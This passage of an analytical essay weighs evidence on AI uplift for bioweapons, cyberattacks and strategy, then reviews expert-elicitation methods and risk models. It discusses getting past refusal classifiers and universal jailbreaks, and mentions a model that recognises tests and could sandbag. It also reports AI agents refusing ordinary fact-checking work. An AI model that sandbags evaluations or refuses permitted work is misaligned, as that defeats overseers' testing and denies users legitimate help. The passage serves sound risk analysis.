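The SecureBio essay also complicates claims about AI uplift. If novices can learn basic laboratory skills in a few weeks without AI, AI can add little there except speed, and most of the uplift would have to come from help with harder skills. The essay gives a reason to think that biological misuse is easier than many people assume, but not yet a reason to think that AI makes it easier. Jia and colleagues leave that question to a later post.

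In cyber, simulation differs from practice mainly because real organisations defend themselves. Even the UK AI Security Institute's hardest range reproduced this only partly. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that in tests by Irregular, GPT-6.2 Astra found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used systems, but no model succeeded against a fully protected target, and the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved.

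Anthropic reported in 2025 that criminals and state-backed hackers had used its models in attacks on real organisations. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws* recounts that in July 2026 AI agents in a test breached systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These cases show, as no simulation can, that AI can work against some live systems. They don't show how many attempts fail, or how well the human attackers would have done without AI.

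The evidence for this premise is weakest in strategy, because most tests there grade answers that nobody acts on. A convincing test would have people carry out AI plans against opponents who adapt, and compare their results with those of people who made their own plans.

### Is expertise what holds people back?

David Manheim, a biosecurity researcher interviewed in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, thinks the first question about terrorism is "why there is so little of it", and he answers that most people don't want to commit it. If so, an AI that teaches biology to everyone would almost always be helping people who will never misuse it.

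The usual reply is that the few people who want to cause mass harm rarely have the skills to do it, and that AI could give them those skills. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made this argument. Suppose one person in a million has the intent and, independently, one in ten thousand has the skill. In a population of a billion, 1,000 people have the intent, and on average 0.1 people have both. If AI raises the share with the skill to one in a hundred and the share with the intent stays the same, that average rises to ten.

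The numbers are invented, and the ten people would still need materials, money and somewhere to work. Skill and intent are also unlikely to be independent. Years of scientific training may leave people with careers they don't want to lose, which would make skilled people less likely than average to intend harm. In that case AI could add more risk than the calculation suggests, because it would give skills to people who never had that training.

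Another objection is that a violent person can choose a much simpler weapon than a pathogen. A comment on the blog Owl Posting, apparently from someone at SecureBio, replies that anyone who wants to kill tens of millions has essentially only two options, nuclear weapons and pandemics. That is a good reply for people with that aim, but they are a small part of the already small group who want to commit terrorism. Olvera's *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* found that experts disagreed about both the technical difficulty and whether anyone would notice the work.

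Uplift also depends on the attacker. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* summarises a RAND report which concludes that limits on materials and information might stop individuals with few resources, but that states and other well-resourced groups might get round them. An individual who gets expertise from an AI may therefore still lack materials. A well-resourced group can get materials more easily, but it can also hire some experts, so it may need the AI less.

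The premise is more plausible in cyber, where an attacker needs little more than a computer and an internet connection, and many people want to steal money. Expertise could well be the scarcest input there. But criminals can already buy tools and services from specialists, so for some of them AI may replace a purchase rather than make a new kind of attack possible.

Real-world uplift is least plausible in strategy. Governments already employ trained planners, and a lack of money, forces or political support usually limits them. A small group without a planner might gain more, since AI can help with research and planning, as Olvera accepts. The physical steps would still be an obstacle.

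### Do safeguards remove the help?

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add classifiers, which are separate systems that detect and block such requests. On SecureBio's test of these protections, the best systems refuse more than 90% of high-risk biology prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66%, while correctly answering 99% of the safe prompts.

A refusal rate has to be very high to stop someone persistent. If refusals were independent, a user who made three different high-risk requests would have a 71% chance of getting at least one answer at a 66% refusal rate (1 − 0.66³), and a 27% chance at a 90% refusal rate. Real refusals are probably not independent, because a system that detects a dangerous topic once tends to detect it again. A developer can also suspend an account after repeated attempts, which a test of single prompts doesn't measure.

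Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) describes a stronger arrangement, in which classifiers pass risky requests to an older, less capable model. Anthropic said that more than 1,000 hours of testing had not produced a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets past the safeguards on all kinds of requests. This is reassuring because a universal jailbreak would be the easiest way to defeat the safeguards, but an attacker with one goal needs only a technique that works for that goal.

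Safeguards also depend on who is using the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations with beneficial purposes can apply for access to Mythos. The general public therefore gets much less help than tests of Mythos suggest, though this may not be true of a malicious employee at an approved organisation.

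A more basic difficulty is that a model's uplift depends on the help people can already get from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) tested several models on an ordinary question about preparing clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The open-weight models all answered, and an expert marked their best two answers at 85%, ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 75%. One harmless question and one marker can't show that open models would help with something dangerous. But where they would, Claude's refusal removes little of the available help, and Claude adds little uplift for anyone who already has the open model.

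Harmful requests are harder to identify in cyber because defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions. OpenAI addressed this in GPT-6 Astra by having the general version review code for security but refuse more advanced requests, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better*. Strategy tasks have almost no comparable safeguards. OpenAI's framework has no category for them, and requests to analyse a rival's weaknesses are usually part of legitimate work.

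### Novices or people with some training?

The trials and the lower biological thresholds focus on novices, partly because there are so many of them that even a tiny increase in each person's chance of success could matter. Novices also start with almost no relevant skill, which leaves plenty of room for improvement.

People with some training could still account for more of the added risk. Suppose AI raises the chance of success from 0.01% to 0.02% for each of 10,000 novices and from 5% to 15% for each of 100 trained people, and everyone makes an attempt. The AI adds one success among the novices and ten among the trained people. The trained people's chances rose by a somewhat larger factor, but the difference is large because they started with a much higher chance of success.

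Trained people would probably get more out of the same answers, because they are more likely to recognise a mistake, have access to a laboratory and know which detail matters. Reilly and colleagues found that one-sentence hints brought out knowledge that the AI agents had but had not used. A trained person could sometimes supply such a hint, but a novice usually could not. The cyber evidence is mixed. Experienced teams seemed to gain the most in Hack The Box's competition, but novices gained the most in the RAND trial.

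The group with some training is also sizable. Jia and colleagues cite an estimate that US institutions awarded about 131,500 biology and biomedical degrees in 2022. At that rate, more than 1.3 million people would graduate in ten years. Most will never work with viruses, but they already have knowledge that participants in the novice trials had to acquire.

Both companies' lower thresholds cover people with a basic technical background, which for Anthropic can mean a science degree. The Amazon study excluded people with a relevant degree, and the laboratory trial recruited people with minimal laboratory experience. Both studies may therefore understate uplift for some of the people the thresholds are meant to cover.

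Few trials study this middle group, so most of the evidence is about people who know very little or a great deal. Anthropic has tested people with PhDs, but in small groups and on written work. Trained participants are harder to recruit and cost more, and a trial that comes close to dangerous work is more worrying when the participants might be able to finish that work.

### How developers decide without proof

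A developer deciding whether to release a model can't wait for all five premises to be settled, so it often relies on a rule-out test, which a dangerous model would be very likely to pass. If the model fails, the developer concludes that it lacks the dangerous capability. But if the model passes, the question remains open, because harmless models may pass too.

Suppose that 95% of dangerous models and 50% of harmless ones would pass a particular test, and that a developer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that its model is dangerous. After a failure, the probability falls to

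(0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 2.4%.

After a pass, it rises to only

(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 32%.

The developer has failed to rule out the capability, but the model is still more likely to be harmless than dangerous. Most developers were in this position with biology once their models began to outscore experts.

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in 2025, it treated the system as High in biology and chemistry and activated the matching safeguards as a precaution. It acknowledged that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The classification was a decision about how to treat the model under uncertainty, not a finding that novices can now make biological weapons.

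Cyber went through the same stages much faster. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its forthcoming Astra model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical. Even so, the company paused Astra activities that did not meet its stricter security requirements. Less than a month later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that the model met the Critical threshold.

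Developers tie these decisions to fixed levels of capability. The table gives the judgements in Anthropic's card from September 2026 and OpenAI's from November.

| Level | What the model could do | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's CB-1 | Meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon | Claude Mythos 5.1 reaches it |
| Anthropic's CB-2 | Functionally replace the rare experts needed for novel weapons | Claude Mythos 5.1 falls short |
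| OpenAI's High, biology and chemistry | Meaningfully help a novice create a known threat | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol reach it |
| OpenAI's Critical, cyber | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or carry out novel attacks on them from a general goal, without human guidance | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol reach it |

The CB-2 definition assumes the fourth premise. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes rare expert talent as "the limiting factor in developing novel weapons". If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right that success depends on whole teams and on making many stages work together, a model could replace an individual expert and still not make such weapons feasible. Anthropic holds its judgement on CB-2 "with some uncertainty", so it is best read as meaning that the model probably falls short, which is weaker than ruling CB-2 out.

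OpenAI's Critical finding for GPT-6.2 is compatible with Irregular's 15 unsolved challenges. A model needs to meet only one of OpenAI's two conditions for Critical, and the first concerns "many" hardened systems, not all of them. A model can therefore reach Critical and still fail against the best-protected targets.

The table has no Critical judgement for biology because OpenAI has not declared one. The blogger thezvi doubts that the GPT-6.2 models have reached that level but isn't confident that they haven't. The two outside experts' finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is weak at devising new biological threats gives OpenAI's position some support.

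The thresholds can also change. Besides the reworded threshold for novel weapons, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists an update to the threshold for automated AI research. Such a revision can change a model's status even if the model stays the same.

### Should a failed rule-out trigger action?

Safeguards can be justified even when the capability is unlikely, because their burden may be much smaller than the loss they prevent. If the burden is one unit, and safeguards prevent a loss of 100 units whenever the capability is real, they are worth having once the probability of the capability exceeds 1%. The model in the example, at 32%, is far above that threshold. Proof may also come only from an actual attack, and the RAND report on biological threats warns that waiting until those threats are undeniable would mean acting too late.

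Successful rule-outs are also becoming less reliable. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than its predecessor did. A model that can tell a test from real use could sandbag, or deliberately underperform, so a low score would no longer be good evidence that it lacks the ability. This is a reason to take a failed rule-out more seriously, since any sandbagging would have made the model look less capable than it is.

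However, the cost argument can justify adding safeguards whatever the test result. In the same example, the model that failed the test still had a 2.4% chance of being dangerous, which is also above 1%. By that reasoning, the developer should add the safeguards to that model too, and there would be no point in running the test. The argument is useful only with realistic figures for both costs.

Caution can have considerable drawbacks. OpenAI acknowledges that its tighter cyber restrictions limit some legitimate research, and that GPT-6.2 is less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026) describes asking AI agents to fact-check a review of biosecurity research. Nearly every model refused at some point, and he eventually did the checking himself. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley warns that exaggerated threat assessments after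 the attacks of 11 September 2001 led to costly and ineffective biosecurity projects.

Developers can reduce these downsides without ignoring the risk, because most precautions are reversible. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 block about 85% fewer biology requests but kept the blocks on sensitive fields such as virology and toxicology. Acting on a failed rule-out is much easier to defend when the restrictions are this narrow and the developer is willing to relax them.

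It would be easier still if developers stated in advance which results would lead them to tighten or relax a restriction. OpenAI has not yet set even an indicative threshold for concerning uplift in its simulated laboratory test. Without one, the results may alarm or reassure people, but they don't commit OpenAI to any action.

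## Asking experts for numbers, and why their ranges are wide

Researchers can't directly measure how much harm a given test score implies, because they can't run a controlled trial on real terrorists or test a model that doesn't exist yet. To get a figure, they ask specialists for estimates with ranges, a method called expert elicitation. The answers about AI risk vary enormously. In one survey on biological risk, the 75th percentile of the answers was 200 times the 25th.

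### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's test questions

When a committee discusses a probability, its members may defer to whoever is most senior or speaks first. The Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s, reduces this problem by keeping the answers anonymous. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes a typical study. Experts read the same briefing, and each privately gives an estimate with written reasons. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, including the reasons behind unusual answers, and the experts revise their estimates. They repeat this until the answers settle or they reach a set number of rounds.

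The method is slow. Three rounds usually take three to four months, and an assessment of five US nuclear plants involved several hundred experts over multiple years. Agreement at the end also doesn't prove the answer is right. An expert may move towards the group because of a good argument, or only because being the outlier is uncomfortable.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a modified version of the Delphi method with open discussion. Experts look into the question and answer it privately, discuss their answers, and then each give a second private estimate. The organisers combine these second estimates. The discussion is useful even without agreement if two experts discover that they understood the question differently, or that one of them knows of evidence the other has missed.

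Under the IDEA protocol, experts give four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. This means they don't have to produce a range that matches a set confidence level, such as 90%. The organisers can then convert all the ranges to the same level, most simply by scaling the distance from the best guess to each limit in proportion. If an expert's best guess is 30% and they are 50% confident in a range of 20% to 40%, the 90% range extends 10 × 90/50 = 18 points each way, from 12% to 48%.

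Psychologists have repeatedly found that people's ranges are too narrow. When people, including experts, give ranges they say they are 90% sure of, the truth usually falls outside those ranges much more than 10% of the time. Stretching the ranges doesn't solve this, because it relies on how confident the experts say they are.

In Roger Cooke's "classical model", from his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*, experts also answer questions whose true answers the organisers know, and those who do well get more weight in the combined estimate. Each expert's weight is the product of a calibration score and a score that rewards narrow ranges. An expert is well calibrated if their 90% ranges contain the true answer about 90% of the time.

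Suppose an expert's 90% ranges contain the truth on only five of ten test questions. A well-calibrated expert's ranges would contain it on five or fewer about 0.16% of the time. Cooke's calibration score is a probability of this kind, but the full version also depends on how often the truth falls above and below the expert's middle estimate. The overconfident expert would therefore get almost no weight, even with ranges half as wide as everyone else's.

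The test questions have to resemble the real ones, which is difficult to achieve for AI risk. An expert who knows last year's ransomware statistics well may have no special insight into how AI will change them.

### SaferAI's cyber models

SaferAI, a research organisation, uses the IDEA protocol to turn benchmark scores into estimates of damage from cyberattacks. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) argue that AI companies base their thresholds on what a model can do, which is only the source of the risk. They also prefer numbers because a claim that uses a word like "significantly" is hard to prove wrong. If an estimate implies a tenfold rise in damage and no rise appears, the estimate needs review.

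Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each one they calculate

expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

The work has five main steps:

1. They split the attack into stages, using a public catalogue of 14 attacker objectives called MITRE ATT&CK, and leave out stages whose failure would not stop the attack.
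2. They estimate each quantity for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. The figures come from incident data and case studies, and an expert reviews them.
3. They pair each quantity with one of two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag tasks, and BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report them.
4. They ask experts what each quantity would be if a particular benchmark task were the hardest the attackers' AI could solve. The experts answer for five tasks of increasing difficulty and give a range each time.
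5. They connect the quantities in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each quantity depends on those that feed into it. A computer then draws random values from the experts' ranges many times, which produces a range for the total damage.

Each stage's probability assumes that the previous stage succeeded, so SaferAI can multiply the probabilities. As on a cyber range, modest gains at every stage can therefore produce a large overall gain.

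Each random draw takes all its values from one expert, because someone who thinks AI helps attackers a lot at one stage probably thinks so at other stages too. Mixing experts within a draw would let high and low estimates cancel out, making the total look more certain than it is.

SaferAI used a panel of human experts to estimate the effect of AI in only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small companies. It approached 43 people, and nine agreed. Each expert was asked for up to 50 estimates per round, covering ten quantities for each of five tasks, and had to give a range and reasons for every estimate. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five different experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

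### What the cyber estimates look like

An earlier SaferAI study shows how much estimates can differ for a single stage. Two panels of cybersecurity experts estimated an attacker's chance of successfully developing malware with AI help, given a 25% chance without it. According to Lorenz and Fritz, the panels' averages differed by 16.6 percentage points across the five tasks. Lorenz and Fritz also put the question to two panels of simulated experts. Across all four panels, the averages ranged from 27% to 34% if the AI could solve only the easiest task, and from 38% to 82%, or about 1.5 to 3.3 times the chance without AI, if it could solve the hardest.

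AI as capable as the best systems of late 2025 increased the estimated damage in seven of the nine fully modeled scenarios. AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks increased it further. Murray and colleagues describe these results as illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

The estimated damage fell in the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by states. This is odd, because attackers who find AI unhelpful can stop using it. One explanation is that the simulated experts thought AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Another is that they gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline estimates had. One of the distributions in SaferAI's models has an average of

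(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

A quantity that can range from 1 to 100, with 10 as its most likely value, averages 23.5. If a simulated expert keeps 10 as the most likely value but narrows the range to 8–12, the average falls to 10. Part of the apparent drop in damage may come from narrower ranges rather than from a belief that AI makes attackers less effective.

In the human panel's results for ransomware against small companies, the average estimated increase in damage was above the middle half of the estimates. One very high answer can cause this. If nine experts think AI multiplies the damage by 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 50, the middle half of the answers runs from 2 to 3, but the average is about 7.6, mostly because of the ninth expert's answer.

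Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts who disagreed with the group gave wider ranges, as they perhaps should if they knew they were outliers. The correlation between an expert's distance from the group and the width of their range averaged 0.38, but varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts. Some experts may therefore have been overconfident, although the outliers could also have been right. In addition, one expert gave a figure three times lower than the no-AI baseline, and another gave the same estimate for every task, regardless of difficulty.

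### Two benchmarks and an uncertain order

Two benchmarks are weak evidence for so many quantities. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that neither tests social engineering (tricking people into giving access), yet the models use them to estimate it. The experts' answers also rose more steeply with BountyBench scores than with Cybench scores, perhaps because BountyBench is more relevant to real attacks. If so, the estimated risk depends partly on which benchmark the researchers paired with each quantity.

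The method also requires tasks in order of difficulty, and neither benchmark provides a reliable order. Cybench uses first solve times, which Murray and colleagues call a noisy measure, partly because a tedious task can take a long time without being hard. BountyBench has no good measure of difficulty, so SaferAI had an AI system rank its tasks in four ways, combined the rankings, and asked a cybersecurity expert to check a subset.

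Even a perfect ranking of tasks would not describe every model, because AI systems don't all solve tasks in the same order. If a model solved the hardest task but failed several easier ones, "the hardest task the AI can solve" would overstate its ability.

The models also assume that attackers can get past an AI's safeguards and that potential victims don't improve their security in response.

Experts who agree about every stage of an attack may still disagree about the total damage. One might expect profitable attacks to attract many more criminals, while another expects companies to spend heavily on security once losses mount. The formula that combines the stage estimates leaves out both effects, so it can hide a disagreement that a direct question about total damage would reveal. But a single estimate of total damage doesn't show where the risk comes from or which stage to defend. It would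 be useful to ask experts for both and investigate any gap between the formula's total and their direct estimate.

### Multiplying uncertain estimates

Ranges grow quickly when researchers multiply several uncertain quantities. Suppose 100 attackers each make 10 attempts a year, each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and each success causes $1 million of damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year. Now suppose each of these four figures could be off by a factor of about 3.2 in either direction, so that each range spans a factor of ten.

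It is easiest to combine the ranges on a logarithmic scale, where multiplication becomes addition and each tenfold range has a width of 1. If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped on that scale, their widths combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

√(1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = 2.

A width of 2 is a hundredfold range, from $1 million to $100 million. This is narrower than the sum of the four widths because independent errors partly cancel. If there are more attackers than the experts think, each attack may also do less damage.

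If the errors all move together, none cancel and the widths add up to 4, so the range spans a factor of ten thousand, from $100,000 to $1 billion. This could happen if all four estimates rest on the same belief about how useful AI is to criminals. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the width is √10, or about 3.2, and the range spans a factor of roughly 1,450.

Learning more about only one of the quantities does little to narrow the total range. If researchers knew the exact number of attackers, the hundredfold range in the independent case would shrink only to about 54-fold (10 to the power √3). The same applies to SaferAI's models, because all four factors contributed similarly to the uncertainty in the total.

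### Averaging experts who disagree

The method of averaging matters most when experts disagree by a large factor. If one expert puts a risk at 1% and another at 10%, the arithmetic mean is 5.5%. The geometric mean, which is the square root of the two numbers multiplied together, is about 3.2%.

The arithmetic mean is right for someone who thinks one of the two experts is correct but has no idea which. If one expert puts the risk at 1% and the other at 10%, each figure has a 50% chance of being correct, so the overall risk is 5.5%. The geometric mean is more like a compromise between two noisy estimates of the same quantity, where both experts are probably wrong and the truth lies somewhere in between.

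Low estimates have very little effect on an arithmetic mean. If one expert says 10% and the other says 0.01% instead of 1%, the arithmetic mean drops only from 5.5% to about 5.0%, while the geometric mean drops tenfold, from about 3.2% to about 0.3%. A single expert can therefore dominate an arithmetic mean with a very high estimate, or a geometric mean with a very low one. The median avoids both problems in a large panel, but it ignores how extreme the highest and lowest estimates are.

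SaferAI's random draws weight every expert equally, so its average damage figure behaves like an arithmetic mean. The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians in its work on biological risk. The two organizations' headline figures couldn't be compared fairly even if they covered the same subject.

### What experts predicted about AI and epidemics

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) report the Forecasting Research Institute's study of AI and biological risk in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, calls it the largest study of expert views on the subject. The researchers asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters for the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They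 then asked how the answer would change if AI reached various abilities.

| Assumption | Median expert's annual risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five virologist teams on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesize influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards against jailbreaks and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the top virology team on the test by April 2025, within months of the survey. The participants were experts in the field being tested, but the median participant didn't expect this until after 2030, more than five years later.

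The risk may not be 1.5% now. The participants were imagining that AI would reach this level by early 2026, which most considered unlikely. Success that early would have suggested to them that AI in general was improving faster than expected, which may explain some of the increase from 0.3%. After seeing how AI reached this level, they might decide that the test was easier than they had thought, or less closely related to the risk.

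A later survey by the institute, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues), supports this more cautious reading. It asked 77 people how likely a human-caused outbreak was in 2028. When they answered, o3 had been matching the virologists for months, but the median was still 0.3%. The comparison is rough because the respondents were different and the question also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion of damage. But if experts believed that AI matching the virologists made an epidemic five times as likely, the later answer should probably have been higher.

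*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates a narrower risk, an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist. The annual risk might rise from 0.1% to 0.6% if AI enabled an additional 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to synthesize a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also produced significant results in a study of operational planning. Experts and forecasters who reviewed the report gave similar medians, with high uncertainty. Luca Righetti worked on both this report and the larger study, so the report is not fully independent confirmation of that study.

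### Forecasts that reality could check

Forecasts of epidemics are almost impossible to score, because most years would pass without an epidemic whether the risk was 0.3% or 1.5%. Parry and colleagues therefore also asked their participants to predict the result of Active Site's laboratory trial, in which novices tried to complete three core tasks with or without AI.

| Group | Internet only | Internet and AI |
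|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virology experts (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Most people expected the novices to do better than they did and AI to help more than it did. The virologists' predictions were furthest from the result, although they knew the laboratory work best. Perhaps people who have practised a skill for years forget how hard it was to learn. However, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and a single trial is limited evidence of anyone's judgement.

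Across the two studies, experts expected AI to match virologists on a written test later than it did, but they overestimated how much AI would help novices in a laboratory. It would therefore be a mistake to correct for the missed 2030 date by assuming that experts always underestimate AI.

Parry and colleagues also came close to testing Cooke's idea. They scored everyone on 12 questions with known answers and looked separately at the 15 most accurate people. This group put the risk of an outbreak at 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole sample. The middle half of the group's answers ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, a more than 70-fold range, while the middle half of the whole sample's ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Using only the most accurate forecasters' answers would have lowered the estimate somewhat but still left a very wide range.

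### Can AI systems replace the panel?

AI systems can answer thousands of questions in the time it takes to schedule one meeting of experts. Lorenz and Fritz tested GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 in place of human participants in a Delphi study. Five simulated experts with different backgrounds made estimates, an AI mediator summarised their reasons, and the experts revised their estimates.

Since nobody knows the true probability of a successful attack, Lorenz and Fritz tested the panels on quantities with known values. They hid one AI agent's score on a cyber benchmark and asked the panel to estimate it from the other scores. The correlation between estimated and actual scores was 0.87 to 0.95. On Cybench, the estimates were little better than noise at first but became accurate once the panel learned the agents' names and descriptions.

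This shows that the AI systems use the evidence they receive, but it may mostly reflect their ability to identify strong AI agents. Someone could rank every agent correctly without being able to estimate how much a strong one would help a criminal.

The comparison with human experts is closer to the real task. On the question about malware, GPT-5.1's panel was within 5.0 points of one human panel on average, while the two human panels were 16.6 points apart. Lorenz and Fritz conclude that the AI panel was closer to a human panel than the human panels were to each other. This is true, but GPT-5.1's panel was also at least 11.6 points from the other human panel (16.6 − 5.0). Claude Opus 4.1's panel was 12.8 points from the first human panel, and its estimates were systematically higher. On one task, the AI panels averaged 51% to 61% and the human panels averaged 30% to 39%, so the AI estimates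 did not always fall within the range of human opinion.

The simulated experts are also less varied than real ones. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced the five specialists with identical superforecasters, the estimates changed by only two or three points. They take this to mean that the Delphi structure matters more than the individual roles. It could equally mean that five answers from one model are more like one expert's repeated answers than those of a five-person panel.

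SaferAI's comparison is less encouraging. Murray and colleagues found that simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But the simulated experts often gave lower estimates for quantities such as the number of attackers, by as much as 70%. When the estimates were multiplied together, the human panel's figure for the increase in total damage could be more than ten times the AI panel's. The simulated experts also disagreed with one another less than the humans did, and sometimes predicted less risk from an AI that could solve harder tasks.

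The human estimates aren't necessarily more accurate, since nobody knows the true values and people overestimated AI's help in the laboratory trial. But the AI panels' narrow ranges are a good reason not to replace human panels with them yet, because a decision-maker could mistake similar answers for certainty. AI panels are better suited to checking how an estimate changes when one piece of evidence does, which would exhaust a human panel, and to filling in the less important parts of a model.

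### Missing data and real disagreement

Experts' ranges are wide partly because data is missing. Murray and colleagues note that attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often hide attacks, so even the success rates without AI are uncertain. Better incident records would narrow those ranges, just as more long tasks would narrow the intervals around time horizons.

The rest comes from disagreement about how the world works, which more benchmark questions would not settle. Experts can accept the same benchmark scores and still disagree about whether a novice could use the AI's advice in a laboratory, or whether terrorism is rare because people lack skill or because few want to commit it.

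Suppose one expert estimates a risk at 1% and another at 10%, and each thinks they could be wrong by a factor of two. Together their ranges run from 0.5% to 20%, a factor of 40. If better data removed all the uncertainty each expert admits to but didn't change their views of the world, their estimates would still differ by a factor of ten. Only evidence about the point on which they disagree would close that gap.

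The laboratory trial provided some evidence of that kind, because it tested whether AI's knowledge helps people do physical work. The result surprised most of the forecasters but had only a modest effect on their estimates of outbreak risk. Of the 65 people who answered Parry and colleagues' second survey, 26 lowered their estimate after learning the result, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

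In the second survey, opinions about outbreak risk under various future trial results covered a much narrower range. Participants had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial result, so some may have moved towards the group instead of responding to the evidence.

Agreement among experts can also hide uncertainty they all share. When Parry and colleagues asked experts to forecast a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models, the median forecast for the AI group was a 7% success rate, and the middle half of the forecasts lay between 6% and 7.5%. Even if the true rate were exactly 7%, a group of 77 people could easily produce a result anywhere from about 3% to 13% by chance, which is a much wider range than the spread of the forecasts.

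### What a wide range can still decide

A wide range is enough for a decision when every value in it leads to the same choice. In the earlier example, expected damage was between $1 million and $100 million a year. A precaution that costs $200,000 a year and halves the damage would save at least $500,000 a year, so it is worthwhile throughout that range, and paying for research into the exact damage would waste money.

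A precaution that costs $20 million a year is harder to judge, because it would save between $500,000 and $50 million. Here the decision depends on the average damage, which is higher than the middle estimate of $10 million because the high values raise it. If the limits are a 90% range and the estimates are bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the average is about $27 million. Halving it would save about $13 million, so the precaution wouldn't be worth its cost.

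If the four errors move together, the middle estimate is still $10 million, but the average rises to about $500 million and the precaution becomes an excellent investment. That average depends heavily on rare, extreme outcomes that nobody can estimate well, so taking it literally would be unwise. Still, it shows that a decision-maker may learn more from asking whether the experts' errors share a cause than from narrowing any one estimate.

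Comparisons can also hold when the overall level of risk is very uncertain. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, safeguards and DNA screening reduced the median estimate from 1.25% to 0.4%, or by about two-thirds. If both figures are ten times too high, the reduction is still about two-thirds. Two experts with very different estimates of the chance of an epidemic could therefore agree on which safeguard to adopt first, though perhaps not on how much to spend on it.

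Widely varying estimates are least useful for showing that a risk is below a fixed limit. Suppose a government would restrict a model if the annual risk of a major outbreak exceeded 0.5%. The median estimate in the later survey was 0.3%, but at least a quarter of the participants gave 1% or more. The decision would depend on whether the rule uses the median, the average or a more cautious percentile, and the government should choose which to use before it sees the estimates.
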